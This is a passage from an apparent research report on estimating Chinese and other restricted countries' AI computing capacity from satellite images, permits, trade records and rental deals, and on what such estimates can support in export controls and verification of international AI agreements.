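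The closures were never complete. More than ten overseas users told Bloomberg (2023) that they could still open Wind's other data and had no trouble renewing their subscriptions, although the Wall Street Journal had reported that some think tanks and research firms could not renew. Victor Shih, a political scientist in California, said in South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily* that CNKI had kept thousands of articles from foreign users even before the new limits. He planned to get around those limits with a virtual private network. This can work for a site like Tianyancha, which The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) reported was open only to visitors with an internet address in mainland China.

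These reports are more than three years old, and later research shows that many records are still accessible. C4ADS could still search Xinjiang's project approvals, and Baptista could read purchase records from 2026. Foreigners have lost access to local yearbooks and company records, but the national data-center statistics that matter most here remain public. The government still reports the electricity use of internet data services every month, and it published a new total for AI computing capacity this autumn.

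Individual web pages can disappear too. Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports were later redacted or replaced with malware, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which describes Epoch AI's older database of computing clusters. To protect its own sources, the research team published the database's Chinese entries without identifying details. It also withheld its search method and the names of the Chinese lists it had used, though researchers can ask for access.

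The precaution makes sense, but readers can't check an anonymous entry or tell whether it is the same site as one on another list. Publishing the details, however, may lead a government to close the sources they came from. According to CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid*, the Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing had closed databases partly because it was alarmed by American think-tank reports based on them. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, was one of the think tanks named.

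### China's reasons

Chinese officials have explained the secrecy rules in general terms. In China Daily's *State secrets law revised to handle online leaks* (2024), a commission of the legislature says the country faces "new security challenges at home and abroad", and the national secrecy administration says digital technology has made secrets harder to manage. Neither reason explains why information about computing would be sensitive.

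US sanctions give Chinese operators a more specific reason for secrecy. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, US sanctions often followed Chinese announcements of new supercomputers in the late 2010s and early 2020s. Washington blacklisted the manufacturers Sugon and Phytium and several national computing centers over possible military use. In 2022, China stopped submitting machines to the Top500 list. A Chinese operator that describes its chips today gives US officials information they could use against it, even if it bought every chip legally. The US also uses export controls to limit China's AI computing capacity, which is what outsiders are trying to measure, so Beijing has an interest in keeping it uncertain.

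Secrecy also protects smugglers and their customers, and the US has a legitimate interest in finding them. But the database closures can't have begun as a response to the US chip controls, because the data-export rules took effect a month before the first controls in October 2022. Those rules cover far more than computing. They also hurt China, because foreign investors lost access to ownership records when the country wanted their money.

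### American permits and American secrets

American builders have to disclose much more about their data centers than Chinese builders do. They typically need air-quality permits for their generators, as well as water and building permits, and Epoch AI finds many of these in local governments' online databases. It has also used a tax agreement for one Texas site and a grid operator's list of large new customers. But local governments differ in what they publish, and builders change their plans after filing the permits. Backup generators have also become a weaker guide to how much power a site needs, because the largest AI sites increasingly install less backup capacity than their peak demand.

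Permits are most useful for forecasting, since they can show what a company plans before it starts building. Without these documents, analysts have to wait for construction to start. A list of future sites will therefore tend to understate China's plans more than a list of existing sites understates its current capacity.

Permits rarely reveal which chips a building will hold or who will use them, and American companies are often as secretive about this as Chinese ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* compared its database with public estimates of how many advanced Nvidia chips each company had acquired by the end of 2024. The estimates for Amazon, Google and Tencent cover only purchases made in 2024.

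| Company | Estimated chips | Chips in the database | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 200,000 | None | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 | None | 0% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Tencent | 230,000 | None | 0% |

(The paper's summary gives 10% for Amazon, which contradicts the zero in its detailed comparison.)

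The database also included fewer than 4% of the AI chips that Google makes for itself. Nvidia and AMD benefit from publicity about their customers' big installations, but Google uses its own chips internally and has little reason to announce them. The figures for Chinese companies are probably underestimates, because many Chinese entries list a site's computing capacity without naming the chip.

Judging by this older database, which relied mainly on public announcements, China was no more opaque than the United States. The database covered an estimated 10 to 20% of computing capacity in each country. It had a plausible match for about two-thirds of the largest known Chinese training runs, compared with about half of the largest runs worldwide. The extra information available about the United States is therefore mostly about buildings and power.

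### How large the gap is

Epoch AI's newer database relies on satellite images and permits, and it is much more complete for the United States. It began in November 2025 with 13 sites, all American, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. The estimate for December 3 was 46%. Only three of the 86 sites were in China, according to *The Build-out*, Globaia's visualization of the data.

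Coverage of China must be far below that average. The sites at Horinger, Zhangbei and Ulanqab hold an estimated 236,000 H100e. If about 2.8 million H100e are inside China by the end of 2026, these sites make up about 8% of the total. Suppose China has 15% of the world's capacity, as in Epoch AI's earlier estimate, and the December database includes no other large Chinese site:

Chinese capacity in the database: 15% × 8% ≈ 1% of the world total

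Coverage outside China: (46% − 1%) ÷ 85% ≈ 53%

The database would then cover more than half of the capacity outside China and about a twelfth of the capacity inside it. At the low end of Epoch AI's 90% interval, where global coverage is 30%, it would still cover about a third of the capacity outside China. The result also doesn't depend much on China's share. If that share were 10% instead of 15%, coverage outside China would be 50%.

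Secrecy explains only part of this difference. The database started with American sites, and the United States has more of the very large campuses that Epoch AI looks for first. Epoch AI partly compensates by accepting smaller sites in other countries. Globaia rightly warns that the low number of Chinese sites reflects what open sources can verify and shouldn't be taken to show where companies are building.

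Each year from 2020 to 2024, the Chinese entries in the older database added up to between 10 and 20% of a national total from the market research firm IDC. Fewer Chinese systems entered the database in 2021 and 2022, when owners seem to have become more secretive, but the number rose again in 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* concludes that Chinese secrecy had a limited effect on coverage.

This conclusion depends on IDC's total. If both IDC and Epoch AI missed a secret cluster, the calculated coverage rate would be too high. IDC's figure for the end of 2024 was 725 exaflops in 16-bit format, close to the 748 exaflops that the Chinese ministry reported three months later. That is further evidence that the ministry now uses 16-bit figures, but IDC and the ministry could both have missed the same hidden systems.

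### Which sites outsiders find

The sites that outsiders find are skewed toward new inland campuses, which are the easiest to notice because they replace open land with rows of large buildings and local officials advertise them. Horinger and Zhangbei are both examples. Independent researchers such as Sinocities had mapped the inland hubs before Epoch AI published its estimates.

Data centers below about 10 MW are much harder to find, especially in cities, because their cooling equipment doesn't stand out. By ChinaTalk's spring count, about 1.56 million H100e in China are outside the three known campuses. With Horinger's mix of chips, a 10 MW site would hold about 4,800 H100e, so roughly 330 such sites could hold all of it. China already had 633 large data centers in 2023, by Hanso's figures. Some of the compute must be in larger sites, though, since the ministry counts 52 facilities with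 more than 10,000 chips each.

With some exceptions, Epoch AI lists only data centers that started operating in 2024 or later, because those are more likely to have been designed for AI. If a company filled a 2019 building in Shanghai with new AI servers, the site would normally stay off the list even if Epoch AI knew about it.

This selection can also distort conclusions about which chips China uses. Huawei's chips provide 86% of the estimated computing capacity at the three known campuses, but only around 40% in ChinaTalk's national count, where smuggled chips provide another quarter. None of the three campuses is thought to use smuggled chips, and a company that had them would have good reason to avoid attention. Treating these campuses as typical would therefore make China seem much less dependent on Nvidia than it is.

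Part of that difference could come from a wrong guess about which chips VNET's campus uses. If it uses H20s instead of Huawei chips, Huawei's share of the three-site total falls to 52%, much closer to the national figure.

Military data centers are the hardest to find. China's State Secrets Law requires secrecy at closed military sites and in the areas around them, and the projects aren't advertised to investors. A satellite can photograph a base, but an analyst without a lead would have little reason to examine one plain building there. Missing these sites affects a map of data centers more than an estimate of the national total. If the army buys its chips from Huawei, a good count of Huawei's chip production would include them even if nobody found the building.

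## Other restricted countries and Chinese computing abroad

Outsiders can use the same kinds of evidence in other countries where the United States restricts chip exports, but few have published results. The best-documented case, a data center in the United Arab Emirates, shows that a company's announcements can be far ahead of construction, even in a country that wants publicity for its AI projects.

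### The Ajman data center

In October 2024, Khazna Data Centers, a large builder in the Middle East, announced a site in the emirate of Ajman with 20 data halls of 5 MW each. The Federation of American Scientists compared the company's statements with free satellite images from Google Earth and Sentinel-2.

| Date of image | What the image shows | What Khazna announced around then |
|---|---|---|
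| May 3, 2024 | Two fenced construction yards and some storage units | Nothing |
| October 14, 2024 | The outline of the site and a strip of disturbed ground | October 15: the project has broken ground |
| April 3, 2025 | Unfinished foundations, with bare ground in the east | April 21: the steel structures are complete |
| August 22, 2025 | Steel frame nearly complete, except in the east | |
| November 13, 2025 | A largely advanced roof | |

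The first announcement was accurate, although a sharper image from November 2024 showed that the strip of disturbed ground was the beginning of a road. Khazna's claim that the steel was complete was inaccurate. The Federation bases this judgment mainly on the April 3 image, which was taken 18 days before the press release. Builders can put up a lot of steel in 18 days, so the August image is better evidence. It shows that part of the foundation was still bare four months after Khazna called the steel complete. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures".

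Khazna also pushed back the opening date. It first said the data center would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025, it said an "initial project phase" would be complete in December 2026, at least 15 months after the original date. The Federation considers the new date much more realistic because most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation. The Federation's images end in November 2025, so they can't show whether Khazna met the new date.

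An analyst relying on the first announcement would have added 100 MW to the UAE's capacity in autumn 2025. Assuming that figure is IT power and the halls would be full of H100s, the analyst would have counted about 80,000 H100e that did not exist. All the images in the table were free, so checking a construction date can be cheap once the location is known.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

The public evidence on Russia consists of a few company statements and trade records. Yandex, the country's largest internet company, entered three machines in the Top500 list of supercomputers in 2021. Together they had about 3,800 Nvidia A100s, or roughly 1,200 H100e. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported from trade records that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 Dell AI servers to Russia between April and August that year. Each server normally holds eight chips, so the shipments would have contained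 about 8,900. If they were all H100s, the shipments had about seven times as much computing power as Yandex's three machines. If they were A100s, the total was about 2,800 H100e.

These figures are far too incomplete for a national total, because they leave out other trade routes, later shipments and whatever computing Russian companies rent abroad. But they suggest that the quantities are small by Chinese standards, since 8,900 H100e is about 0.5% of what ChinaTalk counted inside China.

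Satellite images are also less useful for a stock of this size. Analysts tend to miss data centers below 10 MW, and a single site with 8,900 H100s would need about 11 MW of IT power. They would probably miss the same chips if they were divided among three or four buildings.

There is almost no reliable public information about AI computing in Iran and North Korea. Iran unveiled a university supercomputer called Simorgh in 2021, with a stated speed of about half a petaflop, but this doesn't show what AI chips Iranian buyers may have obtained since. North Korean scientists have published papers on machine learning, which are evidence of research skills but not of how many chips the state owns. Neither country has a chip maker like Huawei whose output analysts could estimate, or an equivalent of the Chinese tenders and local press reports that lead researchers to a site. Any figure for their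 AI computing capacity would be a guess, but the lack of evidence doesn't show that the capacity is zero.

### Owning and renting abroad

The larger omission from a count inside China's borders is the computing power that Chinese companies use in other countries. Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a US license to receive advanced chips even if its data center is in another country, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. But renting the same chips from a foreign owner required no license until November 2026. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) notes that these rentals were legal even when the data center was in the United States.

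In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that the license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers still applied. But BIS (2026) told genuine data-center operators that, "until further notice", this guidance didn't require them to stop using advanced chips. Some Chinese-owned sites abroad may therefore still use American chips, though nobody has published a separate count of them. Chinese companies could also install Huawei's chips abroad, but Tan reports a severe shortage of Chinese AI chips for export.

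Two of the rental deals have published chip counts. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model, through a Japanese cloud provider. At 2.5 H100e per chip, these deals provide about 5,800 and 37,500 H100e, respectively. Tencent's contract alone would give it more computing power than the 32,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates for Alibaba's whole site in Zhangbei.

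It is harder to tell who uses other sites. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). Satellite images can show a building's cooling equipment as well in Malaysia as in Inner Mongolia, but they cannot show who rents the chips inside.

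### Estimating the rented total

ChinaTalk's central estimate of a little over a million H100e starts with large clusters that Chinese companies have built or reserved abroad. The most important is one that ByteDance uses with the American cloud company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk assigned a range of possible sizes to this cluster, to Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia, and to rentals in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia. It then multiplied the result by an allowance for undiscovered rentals and ran the same kind of simulation as it did for smuggled chips.

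The simulation combines the author's assumptions but can't correct errors in them. INF Tech's and Tencent's contracts make up only 4% of the central estimate, so most of the total depends on sites without a published chip count. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would say.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated a lower and an upper bound. The upper bound starts with the roughly 20 million H100e that leading American chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million, and removing the chips reserved for American AI labs leaves 11 million. King's final upper bound is the roughly 9 million that customers could rent. It isn't a plausible estimate of Chinese use, because Chinese companies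 would have to rent everything available in the world to reach it.

King's lower figure, 670,000 H100e, comes from reports of actual rentals, and she thinks the true figure is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. Some of the reported capacity in Malaysia had yet to open, so the figure is not a strict minimum. It is also not a fully independent check on ChinaTalk's estimate, since both rely on press reports, probably about many of the same deals.

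Nick Corvino's estimate for ChinaTalk of how much computing power China's AI companies need could in principle provide a better check. He estimated that running finished models for users keeps 237,000 H100e busy at any moment. He then assumed that 55% of the chips installed for this work are busy, added 128,000 H100e for training, and assumed that this minimum stock is 20% of all the chips China has:

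237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e

431,000 + 128,000 ≈ 559,000 H100e

559,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

Subtracting the 1.8 million H100e inside China leaves about a million for rented chips, which almost exactly matches ChinaTalk's other estimate. But the match is weak evidence, because Corvino considers anything from 10 to 30% plausible for the last assumption, set here at 20%. At 30%, the total falls to 1.9 million and leaves almost nothing for rentals, while at 10% it rises to 5.6 million and leaves 3.8 million. The 20% also allows for chips in transit or in reserve, which makes less sense for rented chips because a customer has little reason to pay for them before they work.

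Sources also disagree about what the rented chips can be used for. ChinaTalk suggests that network delays probably prevent Chinese companies from using them for large-scale training. This is hard to reconcile with Tan's account of Alibaba and ByteDance, and the technical argument is doubtful. Training requires very fast connections between the chips in a cluster, but not between the cluster and the engineer, who can start a job in Johor from Beijing and wait weeks for the result. A more likely obstacle, raised by a reader of the ChinaTalk article, is that Chinese rules restrict sending user data abroad.

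### What leaving out rentals does to an estimate

Take an invented Chinese AI company that owns chips worth 50,000 H100e in China and rents 15,000 B200s in Japan:

Owned in China: 50,000 H100e

Rented abroad: 15,000 × 2.5 = 37,500 H100e

Available to the company: 87,500 H100e

An analyst who counted only the chips in China would miss 43% of the computing power the company can use, and could be even further off in judging its next model. If the chips in China are spread over five sites with 10,000 H100e each, the rented cluster is almost four times as large as any one site, and the company would probably train its biggest model in the rented cluster.

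The same sum works for the country as a whole, starting from the 1.82 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted inside China.

| Assumption about rented chips | Rented (H100e) | Total available (H100e) | Share missed by a count inside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, low end | 600,000 | 2.4 million | 25% |
| King, reported rentals | 670,000 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| ChinaTalk, central estimate | 1,026,000 | 2.8 million | 36% |
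| ChinaTalk, high end | 1.8 million | 3.6 million | 50% |
| King, everything rentable | 9 million | 10.8 million | 83% |

How much rentals matter also depends on how many chips are in China. King says that ChinaTalk's million rented H100e would raise China's computing power by at least 80%, which implies that China has at most about 1.3 million of its own. By ChinaTalk's count, the increase is 56%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's estimate is 452,000. If Epoch AI's central figure replaces ChinaTalk's, China would have about 2 million H100e, and the rented chips would add 51%.

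Rented chips can also cause double counting. A Chinese company uses the cluster in Johor, Malaysia, which an American company rents out. A world total that counts chips by location for some countries and by user for others could include this cluster twice. An analyst should add rentals to China's total only when the question is what Chinese companies can use, and should then subtract them from what is available to everyone else.

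Chinese customers' access to chips rented abroad is also less secure than their access to chips in China. Tan reports that many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have contracts for five to seven years, but a change in US rules could cut them off much sooner.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which came into force on November 19, 2026, requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows the data center will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if an overseas data center takes on such customers after it has received the chips. BIS will decide license applications case by case, so the rule doesn't ban renting computing power to these companies outright.

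The threshold is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 H100s:

790 million ÷ 50,000 = 15,800 units per H100

12 million ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

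The threshold equals 95 ordinary servers with eight chips each. INF Tech's Indonesian chips are almost 8 times the threshold, and Tencent's Japanese contract is almost 50 times. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so a provider can't avoid the rule by dividing a connected cluster among several buildings.

A data center that was already serving Chinese customers above this level has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, so providers may disagree about what they have to do.

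Some rentals can continue without a license. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a user sees. ByteDance, whose business depends on recommending videos, could benefit from this exemption. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a cluster was being used to recommend videos or to train a language model. Smaller rentals in unconnected data centers also need no license, because they stay below the threshold.

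Data centers inside the United States seem to be another exception. Tan explains that a chip sale to a company operating in the country is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives had passed by May 2026, would cover rentals there too. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably rent some chips in the United States but prefer other countries, because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily in the United States. Chinese companies could become more willing to rent there if they lose their options elsewhere.

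Chinese companies began reacting before the rule appeared. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) cites three people who said on November 12 that companies were trying to rent more chips abroad because they expected new restrictions. A week later, Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its global data-center plans, according to Chan's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

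By early December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers, according to four people cited in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* (2026) reports that Tencent was considering moving up to half.

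Chinese chip makers may not be able to fill these orders, since a memory shortage already limits Huawei's production. ChinaTalk's estimate of a million rented H100e dates from the spring, so it may be too low for November, after months of new contracts and a last-minute rush. It could be much too high by March if BIS refuses most of the licenses.

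## What the estimates can support in export controls and international agreements

An estimate that could be off by a factor of two can show that China has far less computing power than the United States, but it can't prove that a particular building holds smuggled chips. It can only sometimes show whether a site is keeping to an agreed limit.

### Do the controls hold back China's total?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations supports the controls and thinks the production figures show they work. In December 2025, he compared the total computing power of the chips Huawei makes in a year with that of Nvidia's output, under two assumptions about Huawei.

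| Assumption | Huawei chips in 2025 | In 2026 | In 2027 | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million | Under 3%, falling to 1% in 2027 |
| High | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million | 5%, falling to 2% in 2027 |

To be very generous, McGuire set the high assumption at twice the largest public estimate for 2025. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did ship about 800,000 chips that year, although a quarter of them were the weaker 910B. Huawei therefore seems to have made about twice as many chips as McGuire's median, but its output is still only 5% of Nvidia's at most.

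Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, drew the opposite conclusion in 2025 and said China was very close behind. He also told President Trump that the United States had to keep exporting chips to stay ahead in AI. Huang had a financial interest, since he expected the restrictions to cost Nvidia $5.5 billion, but some evidence supported him. Blablová and Rahman found that the best Western chip was about three times as fast as Huawei's best in mid-2025, down from roughly ten times in 2018. Chinese chips were also catching up in memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. McGuire, using a different measure of speed, finds a gap of five times, growing to 17 times by late 2027.

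Blablová and Rahman still expected China to stay behind, because it can't make enough chips and Huawei's software is less reliable than Nvidia's. Huang's claim is therefore better supported for individual chips than for China's total output.

Domestic output is also only part of the computing power Chinese companies can use. Huawei makes about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, but Epoch AI had earlier estimated that China had around 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. Both figures can be right because Chinese companies also import, smuggle and rent foreign chips. By ChinaTalk's count, smuggled and rented chips supply 52% of the total. Critics of the controls can call that leakage, while supporters can reply that Chinese companies wouldn't go to such trouble if Huawei's chips were good and plentiful enough.

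Neither argument shows what China would have had without the controls. McGuire says China provided 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before they began, and American chip designers sold about 20 million H100e from 2022 to 2025. If Chinese companies had bought the same share of that computing power, they would have received:

20 million × 20% to 25% = 4 to 5 million H100e

ChinaTalk counts 1.9 million H100e of foreign chips, including rented ones. These figures imply that the controls cut China's access to foreign chips by half or more. But a share of revenue isn't a share of computing power, and American demand grew so fast after 2022 that China's share might have fallen anyway. The estimates are accurate enough to show a large gap, but not to show how much of it the controls caused.

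McGuire also warned about loosening the controls. He calculated that if Nvidia sold three million H200s to China in 2026, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance could each build a data center three times as powerful as the largest one then operating. So far, sales have been much smaller, at roughly 100,000 chips in Nvidia's latest quarter.

### Finding restricted chips at one site

Analysts can learn little from a site's estimated power about whether its chips are restricted. A building with 100 MW of servers could hold about 80,000 H100s or 67,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, and it would look the same from above with either chip.

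Supply figures can rule out the most extreme claims. A 1 GW campus full of Nvidia's B200s would have the computing power of about 1.4 million H100s, three times ChinaTalk's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China. But supply figures can't rule out 5,000 or even 50,000 restricted chips at a particular site.

Purchase records can show the buyer and the chip, but they don't prove delivery. An H200 in China may now be there legally, so an investigator would have to trace that particular chip back to its original sale.

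*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) discusses two ways to help trace AI chips. Governments could search customs data for regions that import far more AI chips than their known data centers need. As a model for follow-up checks, the paper cites the US State Department's Blue Lantern program, which checks sales of American defense equipment before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. Chip makers could also give each advanced chip a unique identifier and a secure way to report its location. This would show directly where the chips are, but it requires an international agreement on how companies make chips, and it would miss chips already in use unless someone retrofitted them.

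Without such measures, an estimate of the chips at a site can help an enforcement agency decide where to look, but it would be weak grounds for punishing the owner.

### How much warning of a very large campus

Data centers take long enough to build that satellite images could give more than a year's notice, provided that someone knows where to look.

| Site | First groundwork | Epoch AI's first date of operation | Interval |
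|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 months |
| VNET Ulanqab | March 2024 | July 2025 | 16 months |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | By May 2024 | September 2025 | About 16 months |

Only Huawei's date of operation comes from turning fans.

These intervals show how much warning was available from the images, which may be more than anyone received. For example, Epoch AI started its public database in November 2025, five months after it now says Horinger's first building was running.

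Cleared ground could also become a warehouse or a factory. An analyst who waits for stronger evidence will have much less time before the site starts operating. VNET's chillers were in place about five months before the first building's estimated start, and Horinger's first building was structurally complete about four months before its fans were seen turning. The eventual size is also hard to judge early on. At Horinger, Huawei cleared a zone that it did not equip for AI chips.

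Governments get more warning of the largest campuses because companies add buildings over several years. At VNET's nine-building section, they would have about three years between land clearing and expected full operation, but much less time to react to the first building.

Documents and job advertisements can add several months of warning. DeepSeek's advertisements for data-center managers in Ulanqab appeared about 20 months before the earliest reported opening date. But these sources also produce false alarms. In Tuoli county in Xinjiang, filed plans amounted to six times the capacity in operation. An analyst could reduce these false alarms by using documents to choose locations and then checking free Sentinel-2 images for cleared ground.

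Observing construction helps little when a company already has empty buildings. Installing the servers may take only about three months, and an observer may see no change until the cooling fans start turning. Chip supply is then a better guide to what is possible. Filling 1 GW would take about 700,000 Huawei 910Cs, nearly half of all the AI chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### Checking a limit of 100,000 H100e per site

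Suppose two countries agree that no data center may hold more than 100,000 H100e. Satellite images show a site with an estimated 170 MW of IT power, and nobody outside knows which chips it uses. If they are H20s or Horinger's mix of Huawei chips, the site could hold between 23,000 and 113,000 H100e.

On those assumptions, the images rule out a large breach but not a small one. Other chips would raise the upper end of the estimate. A site full of H200s could reach about 137,000 H100e, though it would need more H200s than Nvidia's licensed sales in the latest quarter could supply, and a site full of smuggled B200s could reach 240,000 H100e.

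| What the verifier knows | Possible capacity | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| About 170 MW, H20s or Huawei chips | 23,000–113,000 H100e | Probably |
| About 170 MW, all H20s | 23,000–45,000 H100e | Yes |
| About 170 MW, Horinger's mix of Huawei chips | 58,000–113,000 H100e | Probably |
| Horinger's mix, and IT power known to within 10% | 73,000–89,000 H100e | Yes |

Epoch AI's margin of error, a factor of 1.4, covers only 80% of cases. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a site with Horinger's mix and a central estimate of 81,000 H100e has about a one in five chance of exceeding the limit. A government that has given up something valuable in return for the limit is unlikely to accept that risk.

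The same assumptions give the range in which images alone can't settle the question:

100,000 H100e ÷ 476 H100e per MW ÷ 1.4 ≈ 150 MW

100,000 H100e ÷ 189 H100e per MW × 1.4 ≈ 740 MW

A site with an estimated power below 150 MW would be within the limit even with Huawei's chips. A site above 740 MW would exceed it even with H20s, if AI servers filled every rack. The estimates for Horinger, Zhangbei and VNET's campus all fall in between.

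If the chips are H20s, knowing the chip type is enough to tell whether the site exceeds the limit. If they are Huawei's, the verifier also needs a more accurate power estimate, which a document like the cooling permit for Google's Omaha site would probably provide. An inspector who could count the chips wouldn't need a power estimate, because the limit equals about 132,000 Huawei 910Cs or 667,000 H20s.

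The inspector would have to come back, however, because Huawei could exceed the limit without any new construction. Filling the empty racks in Horinger's three working buildings would bring the buildings' total to about 107,000 H100e.

Most published proposals would be harder to check than this invented limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list several of their thresholds. Anthony Aguirre would ban computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second, which is about 51,000 H100e in 8-bit format or 101,000 in 16-bit. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would set the limit at a tenth of that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) would require monitoring above the equivalent of 16 H100s, far too few to recognize from space.

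Some proposals also limit the total number of operations that a developer may use to train one model. Scher and colleagues would set this at 10^24. A site with exactly 100,000 H100e, running at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed, would get there in about three and a half hours:

10^24 ÷ (100,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 12,600 seconds

A site could therefore stay within the size limit and still exceed the training limit within hours, with no visible change to the building. Deliberate concealment would make all of these errors larger.

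### What verification proposals ask of remote observation

Wasil and colleagues describe ten verification methods and sort them by how much cooperation they need. Governments could use satellite images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence without the other side's permission, but would need it to inspect data centers, chip factories and AI developers. Tracking chips, or having them report forbidden uses automatically, would require agreements on hardware design.

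In this scheme, remote observation mainly finds data centers that a country has failed to declare. Wasil and colleagues also suggest estimating a site's number of operations from its energy use, though they warn that this might detect only large violations. The estimate also depends heavily on the type of chip, as the Chinese sites show.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives satellite images a smaller role. It divides the task into four claims that a verifier would have to check, and remote observation helps with only some of them.

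| Claim to check | What remote observation can add | What would do most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| There are no hidden data centers large enough to matter | Candidate sites for inspection | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence agencies, chip tracking |
| Known data centers have declared all their computing | A rough upper limit, from their power | Power sensors, devices that record network traffic, logs kept by the chips |
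| Developers trained and ran their models as declared | Nothing | Repeating parts of the declared work and comparing the results |
| The models meet the agreed rules | Nothing | Tests of the models, data and code |

Baker and colleagues list satellite images and open sources among 15 supplementary methods, which they consider too limited or too easy to evade to settle any of the four claims. They differ from Wasil and colleagues partly in emphasis, since both groups expect images to help inspectors choose where to go. The Chinese evidence supports the more cautious view of what images can establish about a site's chips, but images are more useful for finding large buildings.

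Of the alternatives, Baker and colleagues think that governments could introduce whistleblower programs and interviews with relatively little preparation, but that someone determined to cheat could probably defeat the technical methods until researchers improve them. Many people would be in a position to report a violation. Google's paper on its Gemini models names 1,254 contributors, and that excludes many of the people who build and maintain data centers. Scher and colleagues also propose interviewing cooling technicians and hardware vendors. In China, however, the Counterespionage Law could expose whistleblowers and interviewees to detention or worse, so an agreement would have to give them explicit legal protection.

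Remote observation becomes more useful once a country has declared its sites. Suppose China declared that the 170 MW site held 30,000 H100e, all in Huawei chips. At Horinger's ratio, those chips would need only about 63 MW, well below the low end of the power estimate. The mismatch could have an innocent explanation, such as ordinary servers or empty racks, but it would justify an inspection.

Koopmanschap and Barten think finding undeclared sites would be the first part of an agreement to fail as the limit gets lower. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Heavy electricity use doesn't identify an AI site, since Bitcoin mines and factories can also draw a steady 10 MW or more. China's weaker chips make the search somewhat easier. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that 10,000 H100e need about 10 MW, but with Horinger's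 chip mix they would need 21 MW. A site that size is easier to recognize.

Tracking new chips should be simpler, in their view, because few companies can make advanced chips and the memory they use. This is less true of China, where local companies have begun to make such memory, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as to the better-known ones in Taiwan and South Korea.

### Missiles and data centers

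The first nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union had no inspections. Each side relied on its own satellites, radar and other remote sensors, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). If satellites could verify limits on nuclear missiles, they might seem able to verify limits on data centers, which are much larger.

The comparison with missiles fails because satellites could count the missiles themselves, whereas an AI agreement would limit something inside a building. Two data centers with identical roofs and fans can differ by a factor of 2.5 in computing power, and chips can be replaced without changing the building's exterior. Chips also have many legitimate uses, and a cluster that recommends videos can later be used to train a banned model.

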